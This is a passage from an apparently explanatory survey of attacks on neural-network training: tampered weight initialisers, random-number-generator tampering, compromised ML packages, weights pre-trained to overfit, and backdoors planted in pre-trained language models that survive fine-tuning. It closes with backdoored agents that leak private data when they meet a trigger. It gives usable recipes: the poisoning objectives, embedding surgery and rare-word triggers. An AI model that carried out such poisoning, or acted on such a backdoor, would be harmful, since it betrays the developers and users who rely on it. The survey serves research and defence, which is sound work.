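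Batch normalisation takes each neuron's sum, subtracts its average over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation, usually before the activation function. In the MNIST calculation, a neuron in the upper half of the first layer had an average sum of −4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.45. After batch normalisation the average is zero and the standard deviation is one, so the neuron responds to roughly half of the images. The upper neurons would still respond mainly to images with little ink and the lower ones to images with a lot because of the reordering, so the layer would start with less variety than it should. This might slow training, but gradients would reach all the neurons.

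Layer normalisation looks at one example at a time. It subtracts the average over all the values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, commonly apply it to the input of each block. The inputs x to the first reordered table then add up to zero at the start of training. If each weight in a row is the row's average μ plus a deviation d, the neuron's sum is

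Σ (μ + d_j) · x_j = μ · Σ x_j + Σ d_j · x_j = Σ d_j · x_j.

The row average, on which the attack depends, cancels out. Only the random deviations remain, and their sum is as likely to be positive as negative. Many recent language models use a variant that rescales the values without subtracting their average. The row average then cancels only approximately, but the inputs still include both positive and negative values, which weakens the attack considerably.

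Layer normalisation helps less if it comes between the weights and the ReLU. Half of the first layer's sums are near −4.1 and the other half near +4.1, so their average is already about zero. Normalisation only shrinks them to about −1 and +1, and the neurons with negative sums still output zero. In the second layer, all the sums are strongly negative by similar amounts, so subtracting their average makes about half of them positive. The network could then train, but at first only half of its first layer would be active.

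A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the signal and the gradient can bypass a block that outputs zero. In a transformer, the attacker could at worst disable some blocks. But the original residual networks for images apply a ReLU after the addition. Without normalisation, the second reordered layer would add a large negative number to every channel, and this ReLU would turn the result into zero. These networks normally include batch normalisation, which prevents this. However, *A Robust Initialization of Residual Blocks for Effective ResNet Training* (2021) describes residual networks that reach competitive accuracy without batch normalisation, using a small design change and suitable initial weights. Such networks may be more exposed to reordering.

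GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use, would allow neurons to keep learning if the attack pushed them slightly below zero, but not if they were in an evenly split network without normalisation. In principle, every neuron receives some gradient because GELU never becomes completely flat for negative inputs, but its slope is only about −0.0003 at an input of −4.1. At −46, the typical sum in the second layer of the MNIST example, the slope is too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

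Normalisation therefore probably removes much of the attack's effect in most current networks. An attacker could try to get around this by changing the normalisation layers, which have a scale and a shift for each neuron. A large negative shift would switch a neuron off again. But libraries normally set every scale to one and every shift to zero, so anyone who printed these values would see the change.

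Other choices of initial weights can still matter in networks with these components. In *GradInit* (2021), a 1,202-layer residual network trained from He initialisation was less accurate than a 110-layer one. Adjusting the initial weights before training improved both, and in another comparison the same method raised accuracy after the first epoch from 12.57% to 47.79%. An attacker could try to adjust the weights to lower accuracy instead, though changing their size would show up in their variance.

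### Tests of random numbers in software libraries

A library's own tests could catch a tampered initialiser before any user trains with it. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined 13 machine-learning frameworks and related libraries and found few tests that would do this. Most check that the same seed gives the same numbers or that the numbers fall within the expected bounds. Very few check whether the numbers follow the right distribution. PyTorch has such a test only for a module that none of its machine-learning functions use.

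Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that monitors the random functions in a library. They cite the reordering attack but tested the tool on a different one, in which they changed PyTorch's He initialiser to return weights from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian. RNGGuard detected the change in two ways. The altered function called the wrong random routine, and its output failed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether a set of numbers could have come from a stated distribution.

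The reordering attack would be harder for RNGGuard to detect, because the attacker can call the correct routine and rearrange the numbers afterwards, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ignores order. RNGGuard tests samples of 100 numbers, and the result would depend on where it took them from. A sample of 100 neighbouring weights from the first rows of a reordered table would be all negative and would clearly fail. A sample taken from the generator's output before the reordering, or at random from the whole table, would pass.

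Tampering with the random number generator can be even harder to detect. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson attacked randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to inputs to certify that small changes won't alter a network's answer. Replacing the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution worked but was detectable. Flipping selected bits in the Gaussian generator also worked, and was very hard to detect using the default settings of the standard tests from NIST, the American standards institute. This attack didn't involve initial weights, but many initialisers use the same kind of generator.

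### Compromised machine-learning packages

The attack also requires the victim to run a tampered library, and attackers have put malicious code into machine-learning software several times. In December 2022, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux could receive a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies. The package sent system information and private files to the attacker. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images. Neither program was designed to tamper with initial weights.

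*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites two more cases: the backdoor in XZ Utils (a set of compression tools) and the compromise of LiteLLM (a package that passes requests to language models). Neither package initialises neural networks. The four cases make it plausible that an attacker could reach an initialiser, but they are not examples of adversarial initialisation. They also suggest why such an attack might be rare. Someone who can run code on a developer's computer can make money sooner by stealing passwords or mining cryptocurrency than by making a competitor's network less accurate.

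An attacker inside the library can also interfere with training after the weights are initialised. Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, software that runs and trains neural networks. Users would install it to speed up their work. During training, the extension can read and change the gradients just before each weight update. When an accomplice placed a single specially marked image in the training data, the extension amplified that image's effect until the resulting backdoor worked on more than 97% of triggered images. The extension can also slow training without an accomplice. Five malware scanners failed to detect it.

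Code signing wouldn't stop such an extension, because a signature, like a checksum, doesn't show that the contents are harmless. Reordering needs less code than this attack and acts only once, before training begins. But it leaves evidence in the initial weights, where a developer can find it by averaging the rows.

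## 2019–2020: starting weights that lead to overfitting

A network overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them, so it does well on those examples and poorly on new ones. Liu and colleagues published a paper on initial weights that cause overfitting in June 2019 and presented it in 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They asked why trained networks usually generalise, that is, also do well on new data.

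In 2016, Zhang and others trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks memorised these labels in about as much time as they need to learn the correct ones. Such a network could presumably memorise the correct labels too and then fail on new images, but this rarely happens. The usual explanation was that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent steers training towards simple solutions. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by starting training from a complicated solution and checking whether gradient descent would move away from it.

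The initial weights were built without using the correct labels. Starting from a network that already fitted those labels but generalised badly would have proved little, because gradient descent would have had nothing left to correct.

### Memorising random labels first

The preparation has four steps:

1. Copy each training image R times.
2. In each copy, set a randomly chosen N% of the pixels to zero.
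3. Give each copy a random label, with every class equally likely.
4. Train a randomly initialised network on these copies with plain stochastic gradient descent until it gets all of them right.

The real training starts from the resulting weights and uses the original images with their correct labels. Blanking pixels makes the copies of an image differ from one another, which is necessary for a network to learn a different label for each copy. With more copies, the network has to memorise more. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pixels blanked, the damage grew quickly with the first few copies and more slowly after that, while the computation needed to prepare the weights rises in proportion to R.

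Liu and colleagues illustrated the effect with two well-separated clouds of 50 points each. A small network trained from random starting weights learned a boundary through the middle of the gap. Training on random labels produced a tangled boundary that wound around individual points. When they trained that same network on the correct labels, it separated the clouds perfectly, but the boundary kept unnecessary bends and ran close to some of the points. A new point near one of those bends could easily fall on the wrong side.

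### The loss of accuracy and what prevents it

The main experiments used four convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) and four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), CINIC-10 (90,000 training images) and a restricted version of ImageNet with about 123,000 training photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each setup ran five times with different seeds.

They compared plain stochastic gradient descent with a version that adds three common techniques. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images. Weight decay, also called ℓ2 regularisation, penalises large weights and so shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, here 0.9, to the current one.

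With plain training, the bad start lowered test accuracy by up to 40% on CIFAR-100, though DenseNet40 suffered less than the other networks. With all three aids, both starts led to nearly the same accuracy. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tried every combination:

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy from the bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8% | 56.0% |
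| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Neither training accuracy nor training speed reveals the damage. Accuracy was above 99.99% in every case, and the networks took about the same time to fit the correct labels from either set of starting weights.

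Liu and colleagues conclude that any one aid largely repairs the damage and that any two make the result independent of the starting weights. The second claim is slightly too strong, because augmentation and weight decay together still left a gap of half a point, several times the variation between runs. Momentum alone left a smaller gap. Results with weight decay alone varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points across the five runs, so the average of 83.2% probably combines some runs that recovered well with others that didn't.

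Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern in networks trained on deliberately misleading images to make the networks harder to fool. Starting from weights fitted to random labels led to worse results under plain gradient descent, but the difference almost disappeared with all three aids. They could test only one of the two common methods of this training, because networks trained with the other could not fit random labels.

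### Why plain training stays near the bad start

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during training. They defined the distance between a start W₁ and a finished model W₂ as

d(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖,

where the norm ‖W‖ measures the overall size of the weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plain training from a random start covered a distance of 0.95. From the bad start it covered only 0.21, whereas training with all three aids covered 12.4.

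The weights move a short distance because a network that has memorised random labels needs only small corrections to fit the correct ones. Once it fits them, the training images produce almost no loss, so gradient descent barely changes the weights further. Training therefore ends at the first perfect fit, which is close to the start and keeps much of the starting network's complexity. In ResNet50, the networks trained from the bad start had larger weights than those trained from a random start, and small changes to an image more easily made them misclassify it.

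The distance formula divides by the size of the finished weights, so the distance can be large even when the weights have only shrunk. A distance of 12.4 means the initial weights were between 11.4 and 13.4 times as large as the finished ones, measured by ‖W‖. The distance therefore mostly reflects shrinkage and doesn't measure how much the weights changed relative to one another. The recovery in test accuracy is better evidence that the network left the bad solution.

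Weight decay accounts for the shrinkage. Liu and colleagues used a decay setting of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 150 epochs. In the usual implementation, each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0005 before adding the gradient's contribution. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, the first 150 epochs contain about 58,600 steps, and

(1 − 0.00005)^58,600 ≈ 0.05.

Weight decay alone would leave only about 5% of each initial weight, not counting what the gradients restore. Momentum of 0.9 makes the decay about ten times as fast, which leaves less than a trillionth, so training this long with both practically erases the attacker's starting weights.

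This calculation suggests that a short training run would repair less than a long one. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) similarly concludes that the same network can keep or lose the scale of its initial weights, depending on the number of updates, the batch size, the learning rate and the regularisation.

Momentum works without any weight decay, so shrinking the weights can't be the full explanation. It may work simply by making the steps bigger, since with a momentum of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a very large learning rate for a few steps might also free plain gradient descent from a bad start, so they kept to standard rates to rule this out. But they used the same rates with and without momentum, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of bigger steps from any other effect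 of momentum.

### Escaping with noisy labels

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, tested a way to escape such starting weights without augmentation or weight decay. They began with a ResNet18 that had memorised random labels and then learned the correct labels of CIFAR-10, which left it with perfect training accuracy but 48% test accuracy. Plain stochastic gradient descent would leave these weights unchanged, because its randomness comes from picking different images for each batch, and when every image has a loss of zero, no batch changes the weights.

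Training then continued, but each label had a 0.2 probability of being replaced at random, with new errors drawn at every step. The network can never fit labels that keep changing, so its weights keep moving. Test accuracy rose to within 1% of that of a network trained normally from a random start. A second network, which began at 76% after training on the full dataset at once instead of in batches, recovered completely.

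Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, noisy labels have the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. Training comes close to a point where

L + λR, with λ = ησ² / B,

stops falling. L is the ordinary loss, η the learning rate, σ² the variance of the label noise and B the batch size. R measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in any direction. The noise therefore drives the weights out of narrow valleys and towards flat ones, and in the experiments test accuracy rose as the surroundings became flatter. Momentum of 0.9 increases λ tenfold.

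Narrow valleys may also explain why networks seldom overfit this badly without an attacker. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes training networks on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with wrongly labelled examples added. These networks still fitted the original examples but did worse on new ones, and they lay in regions of weights with much less volume than those around normal solutions. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the original data made a noticeable difference. A random start is unlikely to lead into such a small region. However, Liu and colleagues found that the bad weights were no further from a random start than good solutions were, so an attacker who deliberately trains towards them can reach them easily.

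### When random labels help

Other researchers had found that training on random labels can speed up later training. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In one setting, the second round was faster than training from scratch. It was slower than training from scratch when they changed the scale of the initial random weights and the number of random classes. Across their many experiments, speed-ups were much more common than slowdowns.

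They explain both outcomes. The filters in the first layer adapt to the directions in which small patches of the images vary most, whatever the labels are, and this helps with any later task on similar images. In a simple network, drawing new random filters with the same variances and correlations gave almost all of this benefit. The later layers specialise in the memorised examples. When the task changes, many of their ReLU neurons stop activating, which reduces the network's capacity. The damage resembles that caused by reordering weights, and making the network wider reduced it.

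The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Maennel and colleagues mainly measured training speed, while Liu and colleagues measured final test accuracy. Maennel and colleagues mention that final accuracy on real labels was lower in both of their VGG16 settings, but didn't pursue it. They trained with momentum and without augmentation or weight decay, so momentum alone may not always repair the damage as well as it did for ResNet18. Their two sets of images also didn't overlap, which suggests that an attacker could do some harm with images similar to the victim's, though it's unclear how much.

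In *Learning from Setbacks*, Ravichandran, Dandi and colleagues (2023) asked when starting from weights trained on random labels leads to poor generalisation, and looked for the effect in deliberately simple models. Their candidate explanations include the quality of the network's learned features and complex structure in the data.

### Bad starts without an attacker

Since then, research on bad starting weights has mostly moved to networks that keep learning as new data arrive. These networks gradually become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this loss. Reordered weights leave a network unable to fit its training data, while random labels leave it able to fit the data but not to generalise.

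The second form can arise even when all the data is correct. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) uses a standard test in which a network trains for 100 epochs on half of the data and then for 100 epochs on all of it. This network tends to end up less accurate than one trained from scratch on all the data. Noisy labels can add to the problem, according to *FIRE* (2026). A user therefore can't conclude that somebody tampered with a checkpoint just because it generalises poorly after further training.

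This research also offers repairs for users who want to keep a checkpoint, such as shrinking all the weights and adding some random noise, or resetting only the last layer. In the half-data test, both worked well for VGG16 and sometimes gave better results than a fresh start, but they helped smaller networks only marginally. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that raising the learning rate again relative to the size of the weights can also restore a network's ability to learn new features. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks lose less of this ability when the task changes gradually, whereas Liu and colleagues switched from random to correct labels all at once.

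Random labels have since become a routine test. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses them to measure whether a network can still fit arbitrary data, and reports only training accuracy because random labels contain nothing to generalise from. Liu and colleagues' networks would look healthy by that measure, since they fitted all their training data.

### Overfitting compared with reordering

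Grosse and colleagues later described the method of Liu and colleagues as an attack and compared it with their own. The two differ in most respects that matter to an attacker:

| | Weights trained on random labels | Reordered random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | The victim's images, without labels | None, only the sizes of the layers |
| Damage on CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 falls from 84.8% to 56.0% | LeNet falls from 65% to between 43% and 50% |
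| Signs in the initial weights | Weights are too large | Mean and variance are normal, but the order is not |
| Signs after training | Perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy | Poor accuracy on both |
| Repair | Momentum, augmentation or weight decay | Shuffling or redrawing the weights before training |

Grosse and colleagues claim four advantages for reordering: it doesn't depend on the optimiser or other training settings, it does more damage than overfitting, it preserves the statistics of the weights, and it happens before training. The first matters most because momentum, augmentation and weight decay are standard in image classification, and a developer who used none of them would lose about ten points of accuracy even with ordinary starting weights. The random-label attack therefore works mainly on developers who already train badly. Reordering still worked with Adam, which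 includes momentum, although normalisation layers would probably weaken it.

The claim about damage is doubtful. ResNet18 lost 29 points on CIFAR-10, more than LeNet lost under the shift attack, but small networks lost about 48 points on MNIST under reordering. Nobody has tried both attacks on the same network. The claimed difference in timing is not real for the victim, who receives the weights before training in both cases. The attacker's work does differ, since reordering takes one pass over the weights, while the other attack requires a complete training run on R copies of the victim's data.

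Grosse and colleagues are right about the statistics. The distances for ResNet18 imply that memorising random labels made the weights between 2.3 and 4.6 times as large as ordinary random starting weights, measured by ‖W‖. A victim who expects random weights would notice their larger variance. The attacker could scale the weights back down, as Maennel and colleagues did for other reasons, but the network would still contain the memorised labels.

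Measuring the loss before training should reveal starting weights that come from memorising random labels, and developers often look at the first few loss values anyway. Image classifiers normally use a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct class. With ten classes, an untrained network typically starts near ln 10 ≈ 2.3. A network that has memorised random labels is wrong about nine images in ten, and if it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.001 on those, its loss starts at about 0.9 × 6.9 ≈ 6.2. The exact value depends on how confident the network is.

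After training, overfitting is easier to see than the effect of reordering. ResNet18 had a gap of 44 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 15 points from a random start. A developer who noticed the gap might never suspect the initial weights, but could still repair the damage with more augmentation and stronger weight decay, the usual responses to overfitting, which work whatever the cause. By contrast, the usual responses to low accuracy on both training and test data don't fix a tampered initialiser.

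## 2019–2020: backdoors in pre-trained weights that survive fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes a backdoored checkpoint can't use the backdoor until somebody has trained the weights further. That training may erase it, much as momentum or weight decay erased the memorised labels in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Neural networks often lose old abilities when trained on new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The victim also usually replaces the last layer because the new task has different classes, and this removes any backdoor that depends on one of the old outputs.

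But fine-tuning is usually short, takes small steps and often leaves some layers unchanged. The victim's data also contain no triggers, so fine-tuning does not directly train the network to ignore them. The attacks in this section exploit one or more of these facts.

### Latent backdoors

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, planted backdoors for classes that the checkpoint did not have. In their example, a face-recognition network recognises many celebrities but not Elon Musk. The attacker alters it so that its inner layers respond to anyone with a certain tattoo as they would to Musk. The backdoor stays inactive until a company such as Tesla fine-tunes the network to recognise a group of people that includes Musk. The company's system then identifies anyone with the tattoo as him.

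The attacker works on the output of an inner layer, a long list of numbers that summarises the image for the layers after it. They first give the network a temporary last layer and train it on a few images of the target and many images of other people. They then compute a small square pattern that, pasted onto any image, brings the inner layer's output as close as possible to its output for the target. This pattern becomes the trigger. Next, they adjust the weights to minimise

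ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(F_k(x with trigger), φ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. F_k is the output of layer k, φ is the typical output of that layer for the target, and D is the mean squared difference between them. The constant λ balances the two terms. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer, so none of the checkpoint's outputs corresponds to the target.

If the victim freezes the first k layers, so that fine-tuning leaves them unchanged, an image with the trigger still produces nearly the same numbers at layer k as a photograph of the target. The later layers receive only these numbers, so a network that has learned to recognise the target will also classify the image with the trigger as the target. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training data but does need to know which layers the victim will freeze. Publishers of checkpoints normally recommend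 which layers to freeze, and Yao and colleagues point out that tutorials from Google and Facebook advised retraining only the last layer.

The attack was tested on four tasks, with a trigger covering 4% of the image. In some tests the attacker had 3 to 50 images of the target, and in others only one.

| Victim's task | Attack success, several target images | Attack success, one target image | Clean accuracy with several target images | Clean accuracy from an untampered checkpoint |
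|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues call the clean accuracy comparable, which is true of three tasks. But the face network's accuracy fell by more than five percentage points, which a victim might notice if they also tried another checkpoint. The computed trigger was essential to the attack, which succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs when the triggers were random patterns.

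The attack depends heavily on which layers are frozen. The earliest layer where Yao and colleagues could plant an effective backdoor was the last convolutional layer for traffic signs and the first fully connected layer for the other three tasks. In earlier layers, which often have many more outputs, the optimisation often failed to converge. Of the four defences they tested, only fine-tuning more layers disrupted the backdoor, and this could lower accuracy on clean images.

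### Allowing for the victim's training

People who fine-tune language models often update every layer, so the attacker can't rely on frozen ones. Kurita and colleagues therefore made the victim's training part of the attacker's objective. Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when the network gives the attacker's chosen answer on triggered inputs, and L_FT the victim's ordinary fine-tuning loss. FT(θ) stands for the weights that result when the victim fine-tunes the checkpoint θ. The attacker wants

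θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ)), where FT(θ) ≈ arg min L_FT, starting from θ.

This problem has two levels, because the attacker must solve the victim's training problem for each checkpoint before judging it. The simple alternative is to minimise L_P directly by training on triggered examples, as in *BadNets*. This ignores the victim's fine-tuning, which may overwrite the backdoor, and the poisoning may also make the checkpoint less useful for the victim's task.

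Kurita and colleagues approximated the two-level problem by looking at the victim's first training step. If the victim uses a learning rate η, that step changes the poisoning loss by about

−η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

∇L_P and ∇L_FT are the gradients of the poisoning and fine-tuning losses, and the dot between them is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose a network has two weights, with a poisoning gradient of (2, −1) and a fine-tuning gradient of (1, 3), so the inner product is 2 − 3 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the victim's fine-tuning step raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1, which weakens the backdoor. If the fine-tuning gradient were (3, 1), the inner product would be 5, and the same step would strengthen the backdoor by lowering the poisoning loss by about 0.5.

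The attacker therefore minimises

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

The second term is a penalty that applies only when the two gradients conflict. It equals λ in the first example and zero in the second. Training with this penalty moves the checkpoint towards weights where an ordinary fine-tuning step doesn't damage the backdoor. The same inner product determines how a poisoning step affects the victim's loss, which helps explain why the method also preserved clean accuracy better than simple poisoning.

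The approximation is reliable only for small steps near the published weights. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate.

### Embedding surgery

Kurita and colleagues added a second technique that works only for text. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes an embedding noticeably only if its word occurs in the training data. The embedding of a very rare word, much like a dead neuron, receives almost no gradient and stays as the attacker left it.

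The attacker uses rare strings such as "cf" as triggers. Before the poisoning starts, they replace each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that strongly indicate the desired answer, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive film review. Kurita and colleagues preferred common words for the average because they are more likely to mean the same thing in the victim's data as in the attacker's.

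In one comparison on film reviews, the backdoor succeeded 63.1% of the time when the surgery came before the penalised training, and 34.9% when it came afterwards. Kurita and colleagues concluded that the new embeddings give the training a good starting point for finding weights that keep the backdoor.

### Results on reviews, abusive posts and spam

The main experiments used BERT, a language model that many developers fine-tuned at the time. The victim fine-tuned all its weights on one of three tasks: telling positive from negative film reviews, detecting offensive posts, or detecting spam. The attacker wanted the model to classify negative reviews as positive, offensive posts as harmless and spam as legitimate mail. Kurita and colleagues inserted one, three or 30 trigger words, depending on the usual length of the text.

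In one setting, the attacker had the victim's fine-tuning data, as could happen if the victim used a public dataset. In the other, the attacker had only a substitute dataset for a similar task. The attacker never knew the victim's learning rate or other training settings. The table gives results for both settings, with one substitute dataset per task. The clean scores are accuracy for reviews and macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, for the other tasks.

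| Task and attacker's data | Success, simple poisoning | Success, penalty only | Success, penalty and surgery | Clean score, penalty and surgery | Clean score, untampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, victim's data | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Reviews, substitute (IMDb) | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Offensive posts, victim's data | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
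| Offensive posts, substitute (Jigsaw) | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| Spam, victim's data | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Spam, substitute (Lingspam) | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% | 68.8 | 99.0 |

The attack worked best on film reviews. In one example, adding "cf" to a review of a "lifeless" film raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. The trigger's position hardly mattered. Simple poisoning was often enough, and had a 100% success rate with substitute datasets from Yelp and Amazon. The penalty made the biggest difference with IMDb, whose reviews are much longer than the sentences in the victim's data.

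The trigger can also be a word that people would write anyway. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and the fine-tuned model then classified every negative test sentence as positive once it contained one of these names. Its accuracy on text without a trigger was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to bias automated opinion surveys in its favour without inserting odd strings into anyone's text.

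Spam detection was much harder to attack. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the spam in this dataset has such clear signs, including repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, that a few trigger words can't outweigh them. Simple poisoning appears to have succeeded, but the model scored only 41 on clean data, which suggests that it labelled nearly all mail legitimate. With the substitute data, even the full method produced a spam filter so poor that a victim would probably reject it. The only spam attack that a victim could easily have overlooked required the victim's own data and worked on 57.8% of messages.

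### Higher learning rates

The victim's learning rate had a large effect on the backdoor. Raising it from 0.00002, the value in the main experiments, to 0.00005 lowered the success of the full method on film reviews from 100% to 65%, even though the attacker had the victim's data. When the victim also used smaller batches, success was 63.1% with the victim's data and between 50.0% and 55.8% with the substitutes. On offensive posts, success remained between 81.7% and 100%.

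Without embedding surgery, the backdoor was weaker still on film reviews, and the penalty alone did worse than simple poisoning with the Yelp and Amazon data. Surgery followed by simple poisoning did slightly better than the full method with the Amazon data (57.2% against 55.8%) but clearly worse with the other datasets. The penalty therefore contributes less under rough fine-tuning than the main results suggest.

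Kurita and colleagues checked whether the attack had failed only because the attacker had prepared for a different learning rate. Poisoning the checkpoint with the higher rate and smaller batches didn't help the attack. They conclude that fine-tuning at nearly the highest rate at which training still works can be an effective defence. On film reviews, the higher rate and smaller batches lowered an untampered model's accuracy by about two points.

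Weight decay and plain stochastic gradient descent made no difference to the backdoor. The weight decay result doesn't contradict the experiments of Liu and colleagues, who used much stronger decay. Kurita and colleagues set the decay to 0.00001 and the learning rate to 0.00002, so even 10,000 steps would remove only about two millionths of each weight.

### Poisoning the early layers

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) explains why fine-tuning at a higher learning rate removes backdoors from earlier attacks, and proposes a more durable one. The earlier attacks compute the poisoning loss from the last layer's output, so they mainly change the upper layers. Fine-tuning also changes those layers most. It changes the lower layers, which process more general features of a text, much less.

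The new attack computes a loss at every layer. A single shared classifier takes each layer's summary of the sentence as input. The attacker trains the network so that this classifier outputs the correct label for clean text and the attacker's chosen label for triggered text. This forces even the first layers to respond to the trigger. The attack resembles a latent backdoor, but it doesn't require the victim to freeze any layers.

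The attack can also use a pair of rare words as its trigger. Extra training examples teach the network to ignore either word alone, which makes the trigger much harder to find by testing single words.

The experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001 for film reviews, five times the rate used for poisoning, and 0.00005 for spam. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Simple poisoning | Gradient penalty | Layer-wise, one word | Layer-wise, two words |
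|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews (SST-2) | Same | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| Short reviews (SST-2) | IMDb | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| Long reviews (IMDb) | Same | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| Long reviews (IMDb) | SST-2 | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Spam (Lingspam) | Same | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Spam (Lingspam) | Enron | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
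| Spam (Enron) | Same | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% | 72.4% |
| Spam (Enron) | Lingspam | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 32.2% |

An untampered model misclassified just under 9% of the triggered reviews in the same way, so simple poisoning had almost no remaining effect on short reviews. The layer-wise backdoor survived better but still failed on nearly half of them. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.5% when the attacker had the victim's data.

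The weak results on long reviews come partly from using a single trigger in texts that average 230 words. When the attacker had only the short reviews, using ten triggers per text raised the success rate from 15.0% to 55.7%. The comparison also leaves out embedding surgery because including it was considered unfair, so it shows that poisoning the early layers works better than the gradient penalty alone, but not that it works better than the strongest version of the earlier attack.

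Measurements inside the fine-tuned network supported the explanation. Its early layers still reacted to the trigger, but the effect faded in the top few layers. When the attack used the gradient penalty instead, the early layers responded to the trigger as they did to any other rare word.

### Backdoors in AI agents

Later experiments found backdoors that survived fine-tuning without any special technique. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools or browsing websites. Their backdoor made an agent send private information to the attacker's server whenever it read a harmless-looking piece of text, called the trigger. They planted it by fine-tuning models with 3 to 8 billion weights on recorded tasks, some of which contained the trigger and the harmful action.

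They then fine-tuned such models on clean data, as a developer who had downloaded one might. For τ-Bench, which tests how agents handle customer requests, they used up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general tool use. For WebArena, which tests web browsing, they used the original training data without the poisoned examples. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a developer would have seen only an improvement.

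Half of the examples these models were originally trained on for τ-Bench, and a quarter of those for WebArena, contained the backdoor. Such heavy poisoning makes it easier for a backdoor to persist, and the τ-Bench figure comes from only 25 different test tasks. The results also fit those of Kurita and colleagues, whose simple poisoning often survived fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

Boisvert and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks, on a model with a smaller share of poisoned training examples (5%). After three passes over 200 clean tasks, the agent's success at ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the training did not discourage the harmful action. Even if it had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then completed the task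 would have received the full reward.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

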